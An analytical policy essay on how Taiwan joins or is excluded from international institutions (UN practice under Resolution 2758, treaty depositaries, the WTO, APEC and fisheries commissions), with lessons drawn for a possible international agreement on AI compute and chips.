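UN practice favours Beijing much more than the text of Resolution 2758 does. The Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, calls the island "Taiwan, Province of China". Its Office of Legal Affairs has advised that the UN regards Taiwan as "a province of China with no separate status" and does not consider the authorities in Taipei to have any form of government status. Beijing seems to have been slow to use these opinions. According to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute, a 2022 Chinese white paper was apparently the first PRC document to cite one.

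UN practice affects more than what Taiwan is called. After a severe earthquake struck Taiwan in 1999, Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that the UN had to wait for Beijing's approval before sending a team to assess the damage. UN agencies have also cited the resolution when keeping Taiwan out of health and aviation meetings.

In 2007 Taiwan tried to join the UN convention on discrimination against women. Nauru, then one of its diplomatic partners, forwarded the accession papers to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, who sent them back. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan's status remains 'unsettled'*, he wrote that under Resolution 2758 the UN considered Taiwan "for all purposes to be an integral part" of the PRC. The letter worried Washington and Taipei so much that both tried to keep it secret, and the State Department told the UN that it did not share this view. Taiwan's legislature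 still wrote the convention into domestic law in 2011. Taipei could do the same with the rules of a compute agreement, although a domestic law would not oblige other governments to sell to Taiwan.

The legal weight of this practice is debatable. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo, the International Court of Justice accepted that the later practice of UN organs and affected states can help to interpret a Security Council resolution, and Beijing could extend that reasoning to General Assembly resolutions. But much of the evidence on Taiwan comes from the Secretariat, whose lawyers advise UN officials and cannot decide a question of sovereignty for the member states, several of which have objected. Taipei and Washington have the stronger argument on the resolution's wording, but UN offices follow Beijing's reading, and a treaty that depends on those offices will be subject to it. Even the country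 list for a register of AI chips could raise the problem, because the standard international country codes take their names from the UN and so list Taiwan as a province of China.

### Accession clauses and the choice of depositary

A multilateral treaty normally has a depositary, which keeps the original text and receives signatures and instruments, the formal documents by which governments ratify or join. The depositary's role is supposed to be administrative and impartial. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a state disputes how the depositary has handled a document, the depositary must refer the matter to the signatories and parties. But the depositary must first decide whether to accept the document, and for many global treaties the depositary is the UN Secretary-General.

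Disarmament treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, are often open to "all States", and the drafters of a compute agreement might well copy this formula. It doesn't define which entities count as states. Successive Secretaries-General have said they have no authority to decide this political question, and in 1973 the General Assembly agreed that they should follow the Assembly's practice and ask for its opinion when in doubt. The Secretary-General considers that the Assembly has already answered the question for Taiwan. A United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties, published in about 2003, cites Resolution 2758's recognition of the PRC's delegates as China's only representatives and concludes that he will not accept instruments from the "Taiwan Province of China". This conclusion depends on Taiwan being part of China,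 which the resolution does not state.

Recognition by a dozen governments would not change this. In the 1990s, an entity from the break-up of Yugoslavia that several states already recognised asked to take part in the UN's Economic Commission for Europe as a consultative member. The UN decided it could not be admitted even in that role, because it did not yet meet the "all States" test.

Some treaties instead use the "Vienna formula", which admits members of the UN, its specialised agencies or, in some versions, the IAEA. It also admits parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice and any other state the UN General Assembly invites. Taiwan fits none of these categories, so the formula would exclude it without anyone having to consider whether it is a state.

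The same rules help explain why Beijing resists full membership for Taiwan even in technical agencies. The Cook Islands, a self-governing territory whose foreign affairs and defence New Zealand handled, could not at first join treaties open to "all States". In 1984 the World Health Assembly admitted them to the World Health Organization. The Secretary-General considered that vote enough to settle the question of their statehood, and after other agencies also admitted them, he treated them as eligible for any "all States" treaty. Resolution 2758 would probably stop a Secretary-General from reasoning the same way about Taiwan, but Beijing has little reason to let the question arise.

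Drafters of a compute agreement need not limit membership to "States". The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is also open to certain self-governing territories and international organisations, and a 1963 protocol on sugar was open to any "Government" invited to the negotiating conference. When Southern Rhodesia, which was not independent, asked to join the protocol, the Secretary-General concluded that the council set up to run the sugar agreement could decide whether to admit it. A compute agreement could admit any government invited to the talks, or let its own council rule on applications. The Law of the Sea clauses are a less useful model for Taiwan, because they require the UN to have recognised a territory's self-government or supervised its choice of status. Hong Kong's route into the trade system is no more useful, because it depended on British sponsorship. Taiwan's obvious sponsor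 would be Beijing, and Taipei would concede Beijing's claim to Taiwan by accepting its sponsorship.

Even a well-drafted clause might not work if the Secretary-General administered it. His manual allows entities that are not states to join a treaty that expressly provides for them, but his office also holds that it cannot accept instruments from Taiwan, and it is unclear which rule would prevail. Acceptance might not be final either. In 1997 the Secretary-General accepted Yugoslavia's ratification of the UN climate convention, but after Yugoslavia joined the UN as a new member in 2000, he treated that ratification as void and Yugoslavia had to accede again.

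Negotiators can avoid most of these problems by choosing another depositary. The Vienna Convention allows them to name one or more states, an international organisation or the organisation's chief officer. Spain, for example, is the depositary of the 1976 convention on pollution in the Mediterranean. A depositary outside the UN does not take instructions from the General Assembly, so Resolution 2758 would not oblige it to reject Taiwan's papers. The Secretary-General might not want the role anyway. He generally accepts open treaties of worldwide interest and avoids restricted ones whose administration is closely tied to their substance. A compute agreement among a few chip-producing powers could well fall into the second group.

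Another Cold War device divided the depositary's work among several governments. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, names Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States as joint depositaries. The UN handbook explains that negotiators used this arrangement when they wanted every country to join but could not acknowledge certain governments. A government could deposit its papers in a capital that recognised it, and the other two did not have to deal with it directly. If Washington and Beijing were joint depositaries of a compute agreement, Taipei could send its papers to Washington, and Beijing could state for the record that it did not regard them as the act of a state. The United States would have to be willing to accept papers from the ROC, which it no longer recognises. The Secretary-General's own rules forbid him from serving as one of several depositaries.

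A different depositary gives the negotiators more freedom, but it does not give Taipei a right to join. The agreement still needs a clause that lets Taiwan join, and if the PRC is a party, Beijing has to accept that clause. Whoever the depositary is, the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the Secretariat. A treaty can be valid without registration, but a party cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body, including the International Court of Justice. The Secretariat would probably publish the agreement with a note or a name for Taiwan that Taipei rejects, so the parties would do well to state in the text that such labels do not affect anyone's obligations.

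## Taiwan in the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory

The WTO sets rules for most international trade and settles disputes about them. Taiwan can satisfy its admission clause without being a state, and Beijing accepted the use of that clause. Taiwan has been a full member since 1 January 2002, three weeks after the PRC joined. Its official name there is the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", which lists the main island and three smaller island groups that Taipei controls. The WTO usually shortens this to "Chinese Taipei". Charnovitz (2006), in *Taiwan's WTO Membership and Its International Implications*, called the WTO the only major international organisation in which Taiwan can be a full member.

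### A category with no test of statehood

A customs territory is an area with its own tariffs and its own rules on imports and exports. It usually coincides with a state, but it doesn't have to. The WTO inherited the category from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty whose work it took over in 1995. GATT Article XXXIII allowed "a government acting on behalf of a separate customs territory" to join if the territory had "full autonomy in the conduct of its external commercial relations" and in the other matters the treaty covered. Article XII of the agreement establishing the WTO keeps this test and opens membership to "any State or separate customs territory" that passes it. (APEC uses a different category and admits "economies".)

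The authorities of a separate customs territory must be able in practice to set tariffs, change customs laws and keep promises about either without asking anyone else, and Taipei plainly can. Liu, in *An Entity Sui Generis in the WTO*, concludes that WTO membership is not based on statehood. Article XII of the WTO Agreement also helped Taiwan a little by letting the territory itself accede. Under the GATT, a government had to apply on the territory's behalf, which raised the question of which government that was.

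An applicant that passes the test must still agree on terms with the existing members, and both treaties require two-thirds of them to approve. In practice, the GATT Council handled applications and worked by consensus, so a few governments friendly to Beijing could have delayed Taiwan's application for years.

Hong Kong entered by another route, GATT Article XXVI, which let a member responsible for a territory sponsor it by declaring that the territory had full autonomy in trade. Britain sponsored Hong Kong in April 1986. According to the trade newsletter SUNS (1986), a GATT spokesman described the procedure as automatic, with no vote by the other members. Hong Kong kept its separate seat after 1997 under the name "Hong Kong, China".

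Beijing wanted to sponsor Taiwan's entry in a similar way, but Taiwan applied on its own behalf. Liu writes that Taiwan is apparently the only customs territory to have joined the trading system since 1947 without direct sponsorship by a state that conducted its diplomacy.

### The application of 1 January 1990

Taiwan's history in the GATT worked against it. The ROC was one of the 23 original members but gave notice of withdrawal in 1950. Liu explains that most of the goods that benefited from GATT tariff cuts came from the mainland, where the ROC could no longer carry out its obligations. Raghavan (1990), in *Taiwan's Application for GATT Membership Being Circulated*, adds that the US government had pressed for the withdrawal to deny the PRC the treaty's benefits.

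The ROC returned to the GATT as an observer in 1965, when the members agreed to follow the UN on "essentially political matters". They applied this rule to remove the ROC in November 1971, a few weeks after Resolution 2758. Under that precedent, the resolution could also have kept Taiwan out in 1990. Arthur Dunkel, the GATT's director-general, pointed out in December 1989 that the UN considered Taiwan a province of China.

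Beijing had already told Britain in November 1989 that Taiwan had "no right to accede to GATT on its own". Taiwan's accession could be considered only after China had resumed its own place in the GATT, only with Beijing's approval, and only as a separate customs territory "of China", according to the Chinese government's *Taiwan's Application for the Membership of GATT* (1989). Foreign Minister Qian Qichen publicly repeated the first two conditions the following February, as Raghavan (1990) reported in *China's Conditions for Taiwan's Participation in GATT*.

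Taipei worded its application to give Beijing as little as possible to object to. The letter, dated 1 January 1990, was on Ministry of Economic Affairs letterhead. The minister, Chen Li-an, wrote that "my government" was applying on behalf of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, but he did not name that government. By listing only places that Taipei controlled, he avoided both the old claim to rule the mainland and any suggestion of a new state. He also described the territory as the world's thirteenth-largest trading partner, which gave other governments a commercial reason to want it admitted.

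The application then remained pending for more than two years. President George H. W. Bush backed it in the summer of 1991, and the European Community also became more favourable to it. Balkrishan Zutshi, the Indian ambassador who chaired the GATT Council, negotiated a compromise in private. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the compromise had China's cooperation, and quoted an American official who called it "a consensus arrangement".

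### What the 1992 statement settled

On 29 September 1992 Zutshi read the compromise to the Council, which then set up a working party to examine Taiwan's application. His statement covered one China, the name Taiwan would use, the order of accession and the standing of Taiwan's delegates.

Accounts differ on what the members acknowledged about one China. According to a SUNS report from the day, *GATT Council Establishes Working Party on Accession of "Chinese Taipeh"* (1992), Zutshi said that everyone acknowledged that there was only one China. Kong's *Cross-Taiwan Strait Relations* (2005) cites a later WTO summary in which the members acknowledged "the view" that there was only one China. The second version is close to Washington's guarded wording of 1979. Both versions attribute the proposition to Resolution 2758, although the resolution does not contain the phrase "one China".

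The agreed short name was "Chinese Taipei", which Taiwan's athletes already used at the Olympic Games. It was acceptable partly because it can be translated into Chinese in two ways. Kong explains that in Taipei's version "Chinese" refers to culture, while Beijing's version means "Taipei of China". After both had joined the WTO, Beijing used its own version in Chinese-language trade notices to Taiwan.

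Many members shared Beijing's view that Taiwan should not enter before the PRC, but some did not. Under Zutshi's solution, both working parties would proceed quickly, but the Council would examine the report on China and adopt its terms of entry before turning to Taiwan's. Beijing's own application had been almost frozen since the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and SUNS (1992) reported that the Council also agreed to move it forward in return for considering Taiwan's.

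Finally, Taiwan's delegates would have the same standing as those of Hong Kong and Macau, with no implication for sovereignty. This term was the least popular in Taiwan. *Taiwan*, an article published by UNPO, an organisation for unrepresented nations, criticises the Kuomintang (KMT), then Taiwan's ruling party, for accepting a status like Hong Kong's and giving up any title that implied sovereignty. Taiwan did make a concession, but the statement containing it was an understanding recorded in the Council's minutes, and neither the GATT nor the later WTO agreement makes membership depend on it.

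### From the working party to Doha

Taiwan still had to negotiate like any other applicant, and it applied again under Article XII when the WTO replaced the GATT partway through the process. Its working party held eleven formal meetings between November 1992 and September 2001, seven of them before the end of 1994. *The 2001 WTO accession of the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan* also reports about 200 bilateral meetings with thirty members. The bilateral meetings produced 26 agreements, and Taiwan had concluded the major ones, including those with the United States, the European Union and Japan, by the summer of 1998, according to China Law & Practice's *Taiwan WTO Survey* (2001).

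In July 2000, Beijing tried once more to change the label. In a paper for its own accession talks, it asked the members to describe Taiwan as a "Separate Customs Territory of China". Rita Hayes, the American deputy trade representative, refused. According to Kong, Beijing dropped the wording only because American opposition made it impossible. If the attempt had succeeded, Beijing could have argued that trade across the Taiwan Strait was domestic and therefore not subject to WTO rules.

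The members then followed the agreed order at each stage. In September 2001 they cleared China's terms one day before Taiwan's. At the ministerial conference in Doha, Qatar, they approved China on 10 November and Taiwan on 11 November. China became a member on 11 December and Taiwan on 1 January 2002.

Liu blames the requirement that China enter first for an eleven-year delay, which seems an overstatement. Associated Press' *Taiwan follows China on WTO membership* (2001) reported that Taiwan's terms had been ready for 18 months when the members cleared them. Only those 18 months can fairly be attributed to the requirement, although negotiators who knew that Taiwan had to wait for China had little reason to finish sooner.

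### What membership gives Taiwan

Taiwan has the same trading rights as other WTO members. Other members must apply WTO rules to its goods, notify it of measures that affect it, and consider its requests for consultations, the talks that begin a WTO dispute. Charnovitz adds that Taiwan can bring a case against China before an international tribunal at the WTO and almost nowhere else.

Beijing could have avoided these obligations. Article XIII of the WTO agreement lets any member refuse to apply the rules to another, but only when one of them joins. Neither Beijing nor Taipei used this option. Kong suggests several possible reasons, including a bargain with the other members and a wish to attract Taiwanese business. If Beijing had refused, Taiwan's membership would have been worth much less, since the mainland accounted for about a quarter of Taiwan's trade by 2004.

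A dispute over steel soon tested whether Beijing would treat Taiwan as a member in practice. In 2002 China imposed temporary safeguards (emergency import restrictions) on a range of steel products, including Taiwan's. The two sides' steel industry associations discussed the measures but had no authority to decide whether they complied with WTO rules. Taipei asked for talks through the WTO. Beijing regarded relations with Taiwan as an internal matter and had insisted on keeping them out of the WTO, but in November it wrote to Taiwan's mission in Geneva proposing a meeting.

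The letter called the mission an "economic and trade office". Taiwan replied that it had no obligation to talk until Beijing used the proper title. Beijing gave way, and officials from both sides met in Geneva in December 2002 or January 2003 (Kong gives both dates). They held consultations but did not go before a panel. Beijing left unclear whether it considered the talks part of the WTO's formal process. Still, Beijing had answered a request from Taipei as one member to another, without first requiring Taipei to accept the one-China principle.

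Beijing agreed to talk partly because refusing would have risked its reputation as a new member. Kong thinks a change in Beijing's view of the WTO mattered more. Since Taiwan had joined as a customs territory, nothing it did in the WTO could make it a state, so Beijing could safely talk. Customs territory status therefore lets Taiwan take part and makes its participation less threatening to Beijing.

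The argument about titles continued. The Taipei Times (2001) reported that Taiwan's first representative in Geneva did not receive the title of ambassador, which most members' representatives have. In February 2003 the WTO's director-general, Supachai Panitchpakdi, cited the 1992 statement and asked Taiwan to rename its mission an "office", stop using diplomatic ranks and remove words implying sovereignty from its documents. Taipei blamed Beijing and rejected the request. In 2026 the mission was still calling its head "our ambassador".

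WTO membership has done less for Taiwan in other international organizations. Charnovitz found that by 2006 it had not helped Taiwan take part in the World Health Organization. He also warned that Taiwan's exclusion from the bodies that write international standards was a danger to the WTO. Taiwan can be obliged to take account of these standards without having had any say in them.

### The 2026 conference in Cameroon

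In March 2026 Taiwan missed a WTO ministerial conference for the first time since joining. These conferences are the organisation's highest decision-making body, and Cameroon was to host the fourteenth in its capital, Yaoundé, from 26 to 29 March. On 21 February Cameroon issued the travel papers that Taiwanese delegates needed to reach the meeting. The papers gave their nationality as "Taiwan, Province of China", a name that the UN uses but the WTO does not.

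The *Statement on Visa Exemption Granted by the Host Member of the MC14* (2026), from Taiwan's WTO mission, says that the mission had been asking Cameroon's delegation for a meeting since November 2024 but did not get one until 5 March, with the WTO Secretariat's help. The mission proposed several alternatives based on earlier conferences and set a deadline of 16 March, which it extended at the director-general's suggestion. *Taiwan withdraws from WTO event in Cameroon over national designation* (Chao, 2026) reports that Taiwan's foreign ministry said that Washington and Tokyo had supported its efforts, but that Cameroon called the label its "foreign policy" and would not change it.

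Taiwan announced its withdrawal on the morning of 20 March. Its mission argued in the *Statement on our Involuntary Absence of the MC14* (2026) that the label placed one WTO member under the sovereignty of another, and that a host must give every member's delegates the visas and privileges they need to take part equally.

At 7:18 that evening Cameroon sent a document, dated the previous day, that allowed the delegation to stay for 30 days without visas. It did not mention nationality, according to AFP's *Taiwan to skip WTO conference after labelled 'Province of China'* (2026), so the original objection no longer applied. But the document misspelled several names and, although ten of the delegates were men, listed everyone as a woman except the permanent representative, whose title was given as "Dr". Taipei said that the exemption had come too late to rearrange the journey and that the errors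 might cause trouble at the border.

The WTO's account was more favourable to the host, Cameroon. A WTO spokesperson said that Cameroon issued new visas on 20 March "in line with Taiwan's request" after the director-general stepped in, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says Cameroon visas for WTO summit riddled with errors* (2026). Cameroon's foreign ministry did not respond to Reuters.

Beijing supported Cameroon. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on March 24, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Lin calls the one-China principle "the political prerequisite for the Taiwan region's participation in the WTO" and accuses Taiwan's ruling party of using the WTO conference to promote independence. Article XII contains no such prerequisite. The 1992 statement partly supports Beijing's position because it began with one China, but it also settled on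 "Chinese Taipei" and set sovereignty aside. Beijing tried and failed to add "of China" in 2000, so Cameroon's label went further than the terms on which Taiwan joined.

Cameroon could answer that visas are a matter for its own law and that the 1992 statement does not mention them. Taiwan partly concedes this gap in its own statement, which warns that without "proper institutional constraints" on hosts, any member could be treated the same way. A compute agreement could close the gap by requiring hosts to admit every delegation under its agreed name.

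Taipei had a strong case for refusing the original papers but a weaker one for staying away after the exemption arrived, because the errors were clerical and six days remained before the opening. Still, its worry about the border was reasonable. In June, Taiwan said that Kenya had revoked its scientists' visas at the last minute under Chinese pressure, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says its delegates have been barred from ocean conference in Kenya* (2026).

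Taiwan had no say in the several decisions that ministers adopted in Yaoundé, but its absence did not affect its membership or trading rights. Ministers sent important unfinished texts back to Geneva, where Taiwan has its mission. When an opposition legislator questioned him in August, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung admitted that the case deserved review and said that Taiwan should "participate under protest" in future (周, 2026, *台灣首度被迫缺席WTO會議* ["Taiwan forced to miss a WTO meeting for the first time"]).

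### The conditions behind the formula

The category of separate customs territory was more than forty years old when Taiwan applied, so nobody had to negotiate a clause for Taiwan, and Beijing could object only to how Taipei used the existing one. The drafters of a compute agreement would have to write a new clause, probably with Beijing taking part in the negotiations.

Beijing also badly wanted to join. In 1990 it was an observer with a stalled application, and it needed the approval of members including the United States, which favoured Taiwan's entry. Kong cites this as a main reason Beijing did not block Taiwan, along with the WTO's narrow focus on trade. Washington could reject the "of China" wording in 2000 because Beijing still needed that approval. Beijing would have much more bargaining power in a compute agreement, because the other governments would need its signature from the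 start.

The agreed sequence let Beijing accept Taiwan's membership without appearing to give in. The PRC entered first, as it had demanded in 1989, and Taiwan followed without Beijing's sponsorship. The order mattered far more than the time between the two approvals, which came a day apart at Doha. Taiwan's long wait to join did the trading system little harm because its goods were still traded under other arrangements. Controls on chip production would have a serious gap until they covered Taiwan's fabs, so if they followed a similar sequence, the whole process would have to take days rather than years.

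## Taiwan in APEC as an economy named Chinese Taipei

Ten years before Doha, Taiwan and the PRC had joined another trade body, APEC, on the same day. APEC has 21 members around the Pacific, including the United States, Japan and Russia, whose ministers and leaders meet every year to discuss trade and growth. APEC calls its members "economies" and its decisions bind none of them, which made it easier for Beijing to accept Taiwan. But this informality gave Taiwan little protection when Beijing hosted the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026.

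### An economy instead of a state

APEC has no founding treaty, so it has no accession clause limited to states and no depositary who might return Taiwan's papers. In 1990 its ministers called it "a non-formal forum for consultations" among representatives of economies with strong or growing links in the region, according to an extract in a British Foreign and Commonwealth Office file, *Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC)* (1991). That description covers only trade links, so it is looser than the WTO's test of autonomy.

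Members decide by consensus, and each then chooses how far to carry out what was agreed. In 1994, for example, they adopted expressly non-binding investment principles, according to the Japanese Ministry of Finance's *APEC閣僚会議の概要* ("Outline of APEC ministerial meetings"). Beijing therefore has no enforceable obligations to Taipei under APEC, and does not have to treat Taipei's promises there as the acts of a government. Taiwan can block a consensus, but only on decisions that would not have bound the other members.

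A compute agreement could call its members "economies", as APEC does, a term that has let Taiwan and the PRC sit in the same meetings for 35 years. But APEC's commitments are non-binding, and a compute agreement needs binding obligations. Beijing's acceptance of Taiwan in APEC is therefore weaker evidence that it would accept Taiwan in a compute agreement than its acceptance of Taiwan in the WTO, whose rules are binding.

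### Three entries on one day

APEC started in 1989 with twelve members, which did not include the PRC, Taiwan or Hong Kong. The ministers' 1990 statement singled out all three as important to the region and, in the British extract, still used the name "Taiwan". According to a background note in the FCO file, Beijing suggested joining as a member, with Hong Kong and Taiwan as observers, but the existing members did not favour this.

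South Korea, the host for 1991, had to find a way to admit China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. It still had diplomatic relations with Taipei and none with Beijing. FCO papers show that its negotiator, assistant foreign minister Lee See-young, was due to tell APEC's senior officials on 28 August that there was a consensus to admit all three, and that South Korea would invite them to the ministers' meeting in Seoul in November. Hay-Campbell (1991), an official in the FCO's Economic Relations Department, wrote a few days later that Beijing had never had any fundamental difficulty with Hong Kong's membership, and that the problem had been "finding a suitable form of words to allow Taiwan to join".

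An official working on Hong Kong's entry advised the South Koreans to change "full participants" to "members" in the press release, because Beijing might object to the original wording. According to the FCO file, the South Koreans were reluctant because they had apparently cleared the draft with the other delegations.

The Seoul meeting opened on 12 November 1991. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'3 Chinas' in Korea* (1991), it was the first time that the PRC, Taiwan and Hong Kong had all joined an international economic organisation. The PRC's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, attended even though South Korea did not recognise his government. The joint statement, APEC (1991), lists the participants roughly in alphabetical order, with the PRC after Canada and "Chinese Taipei" between Singapore and Thailand, where "Taiwan" would have been.

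Entering on the same day meant that Beijing did not have to join a body that already included Taiwan, and that Taiwan did not have to wait for Beijing. *No Need to Beg China?* (2016), a history of the accession based partly on interviews with officials, argues that Taiwan's admission resulted from changes in its circumstances and in how the diplomacy was conducted, as well as from Beijing's attitude. This is consistent with the British papers, in which the existing members wanted all three economies to join and Beijing did not get the observer status it had proposed for Taiwan.

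### The memorandum and the habits around it

The terms of Taiwan's entry are in a memorandum of understanding, which is less formal than a treaty. Beijing and Taipei each cite it against the other, partly because they signed different documents. Taiwan's foreign ministry said in May 2026 that the document Taipei signed does not mention one China and provides for Taiwan to take part on an equal basis with other members, according to Taiwan News. The ministry said that in the document Beijing signed, APEC was "taking note of" the one-China principle. If the ministry's description is accurate, Beijing is relying on a statement of its own position that the other members never accepted.

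The name "Chinese Taipei" was part of the terms on which Taiwan joined APEC in 1991, but Beijing usually says "China Taipei" despite Taipei's objections, as The Straits Times' *Taiwan minister makes rare trip to China for APEC event* (2026) reports.

According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *APEC's Continued Salience for Taiwanese Diplomacy* (2021), the memorandum Beijing signed allows Taipei to send only ministers in charge of economic affairs. Beijing argues that this excludes Taiwan's foreign minister and deputy foreign ministers, but Taipei disputes this.

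Taiwan's president is absent from the leaders' meetings as a matter of practice. The 1991 terms could hardly have covered those meetings, which began only in 1993. Catherine Hsu, a Taiwanese foreign ministry official, made this point in 2014 and said there was no written memorandum about the leaders' meeting "whatsoever". The Taipei Times reported that she denied any written document bound Taiwan. That would contradict the ministry's later reliance on its own memorandum, but the newspaper's quotations from her concern only the leaders' meeting.

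The practice began when the United States hosted the first leaders' meeting, in Seattle, and rejected President Lee Teng-hui's request to attend. Lee sent an economic minister, Vincent Siew, instead, and the arrangement became known as the "Seattle model". Later hosts have kept to it. In 2005 South Korea turned down President Chen Shui-bian and then, under pressure from Beijing, rejected his first choice of envoy, the speaker of Taiwan's parliament. President Ma Ying-jeou had much better relations with Beijing, but it also turned him down when he hoped to attend the 2014 summit there.

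The treatment of envoys has varied more. In 2001, when the PRC hosted in Shanghai, it refused a former vice president, Lee Yuan-tsu, and insisted on the economics minister. Taiwan did not attend the leaders' meeting that year. But under Ma, two other former vice presidents, Lien Chan and Siew, went to summits and held talks with the PRC's leaders, as the Global Taiwan Institute recounts. The difference probably depended on relations between Beijing and Taipei, since all three men had held the same office. More recently, Taipei has often sent business leaders, including TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, who had represented it five times by 2021.

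### Taiwan's leverage over the 2026 host

APEC's members choose a host by consensus, so Taiwan had the most leverage before they accepted the PRC's offer at the 2024 summit in Peru. A member of Taiwan's delegation told a Taiwanese broadcaster that Taiwan's talks with the PRC began with whether Taipei would agree to Beijing hosting at all (三立新聞網, *新聞幕後／爭平等尊嚴參與！兩岸為APEC磋商17次 認邀請函爭議屬特例*, 2026). The article's headline refers to 17 rounds of consultation and describes the dispute over the invitation as a special case.

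In return, according to Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung, Beijing promised in writing in 2024 to support Taiwan's equal participation and protect everyone's safety, and other members witnessed the promise. In November 2025, however, Beijing's foreign ministry said that the key to Taiwan's participation was compliance with the one-China principle and the memorandum, "rather than any safety issues". Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to counter China's 'extra condition' to its APEC participation* (2025) reports that Lin called this an "extra condition" and promised countermeasures. By then the members had already accepted Beijing's offer to host. The US State Department also said that Beijing had affirmed equal participation in that offer, and it cited APEC's guidelines for hosting meetings.

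Taipei had some reason to worry about safety. It has no officials stationed in the PRC who could help a delegate in trouble. Liang Wen-chieh of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with Beijing, said that about half of the Taiwanese whom the PRC had questioned or detained on visits were current or retired civil servants. But he thought the risk to APEC delegates was manageable because earlier trips that year had gone smoothly, according to the Taipei Times' *MAC approves China travel for APEC* (2026).

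### One minister refused and another admitted

In September 2026, Beijing prevented Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, from attending an APEC meeting on small businesses in Guangzhou, citing political reasons, according to a Taiwanese official quoted in webindia123's *Taiwan flags improper treatment by China during APEC meetings* (2026). Later that month it admitted the labour minister, Hung Sun-han, to a meeting in Nanjing, making him the first Taiwanese minister to visit the PRC since President Lai Ching-te took office in 2024.

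Hung was the less obvious guest, as a former legislator from Lai's party who had spoken out on human rights in Hong Kong and Tibet. He entered on his APEC invitation, without the permit that the PRC normally requires of Taiwanese visitors. Taipei would have disliked his using the permit because it classes the holder as a resident of Chinese territory. Afterwards he said he had suffered no "downgrading" and had the same rights as other members, according to Focus Taiwan's *Labor minister says no 'downgrading' at China APEC meeting* (2026).

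The memorandum seems to give no basis for excluding Kung, even on Beijing's reading of it. It reportedly allows ministers in charge of economic affairs, which he is, and in 2001 Beijing insisted on receiving the economics minister and nobody else. The Guangzhou meeting also dealt with AI, as the title of APEC's *Ministers Push Innovation and AI to Boost MSME's Business Growth* (2026) indicates. Kung's ministry oversees Taiwan's chip industry, so a similar refusal under a compute agreement would exclude the minister best placed to speak about the fabs.

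### The invitation and the summit

The last dispute before the summit was over how Beijing delivered Taiwan's invitation. In 2014, when the PRC last hosted, a Chinese official delivered it by hand. Taipei asked for the same treatment and complained that Beijing had sent an email instead. Asked about the complaint on 4 November, Zhu Fenglian of Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office said Taiwan could attend if it followed the one-China principle, the memorandum and "established practices", according to Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026).

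Taipei also called for a new written guarantee that Taiwan would take part as an equal. On 11 November the Chinese foreign ministry issued a public statement much like Zhu's, adding that Taiwan's representatives could attend "as normal" on those terms. The next day Lai said Taiwan was taking part on an "equal basis" and named Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer, as his envoy. His spokesperson said Taiwan would ask for any unfair treatment to be corrected immediately, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026). Reuters' *Taiwan's APEC envoy says he will speak with other members* (2026), published the day Shih left for Shenzhen, still describes the guarantee only as something Taiwan had demanded.

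Beijing could easily accept Shih, a businessman who had already been Taiwan's envoy in 2007. He said at the airport that Taiwan would "go with a smile", and he attended the summit as planned. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026) reports that all 21 economies adopted a joint text, the Shenzhen Outlook, but that scholars worried the major powers could still settle matters affecting Taiwan without it. Their worry is understandable, because Trump and Xi met separately in Shenzhen and Taiwan had no seat at that meeting.

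Officials in Taipei said afterwards that the two sides had held 17 rounds of talks between November 2024 and the end of the summit. They listed Kung's exclusion and the form and delivery of the invitation as improper treatment, but also reported that more than 400 people from over 25 ministries and agencies had travelled to the PRC for APEC meetings during the year. They called Beijing's conduct a special case that would set no precedent.

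Beijing maintained that it had followed the rules throughout. On the first evening of the summit, Global Times published a commentary, *Shenzhen APEC* (2026), that presented the event as a chance for Taiwanese people to see the mainland's prosperity for themselves and accused Lai's party of manipulating what they heard about it. Taipei was concerned with its standing as a member, while the newspaper was addressing the Taiwanese public rather than their government.

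### What a host can change

Beijing did not remove Taiwan from APEC or keep its envoy out of the summit, and hundreds of Taiwanese officials attended meetings without reported trouble. But as host, Beijing could refuse a particular minister and choose how to invite the others. Taiwan could not challenge these decisions before a tribunal, as it could in the WTO. It could protest, ask friendly governments for help or stay away. After missing the WTO conference in Cameroon, it chose to attend APEC and complain, much as Lin had recommended in August.

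Taipei has a practical reason, beyond saving face, to insist that 2026 set no precedent. The Seattle model also began with one host's refusal, and more than thirty years later it works almost like a written rule. Beijing now lists "established practices" among its conditions, so the next time it hosts, it could cite the emailed invitation as one of them, although a protest makes this harder.

A compute agreement could leave much less to the host. It could establish a permanent seat for meetings in a country acceptable to both sides, have the secretariat send identical invitations, and let each participant choose its own delegates. If meetings rotated, the agreement could require a government to sign the terms of entry before the others accepted its offer to host, and move the meeting if it broke them. Beijing's written assurances of 2024 carried no such consequence. Taipei would have to accept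 similar limits when it hosted inspectors in Taiwan, and it might want to refuse some of them.

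## Taiwan in fisheries commissions as a "fishing entity"

APEC could admit Taiwan easily because its decisions are not binding. Fisheries commissions, however, set legal limits on how much of a shared stock each fleet may catch, and Taiwan has one of the world's largest tuna fleets. In the 1990s, negotiators created the category of "fishing entity", which lets Taiwan's government accept those limits in writing without signing as a state.

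### A large fleet outside the treaties

On the high seas, beyond any country's waters, the government that registered a fishing boat has the main authority over it. A catch limit works only if that government enforces it. Tuna cross oceans, so boats not bound by the limit can take the fish that others have left.

The commission for the western and central Pacific bases most of its members' dues on their catches, so the dues roughly indicate how much each member fishes there. WCPFC's *First Session of the Commission Summary Record* (2004) sets out the first budget, in which Taiwan owed nearly 17% of the total, more than any member except Japan, and the PRC owed about 2%.

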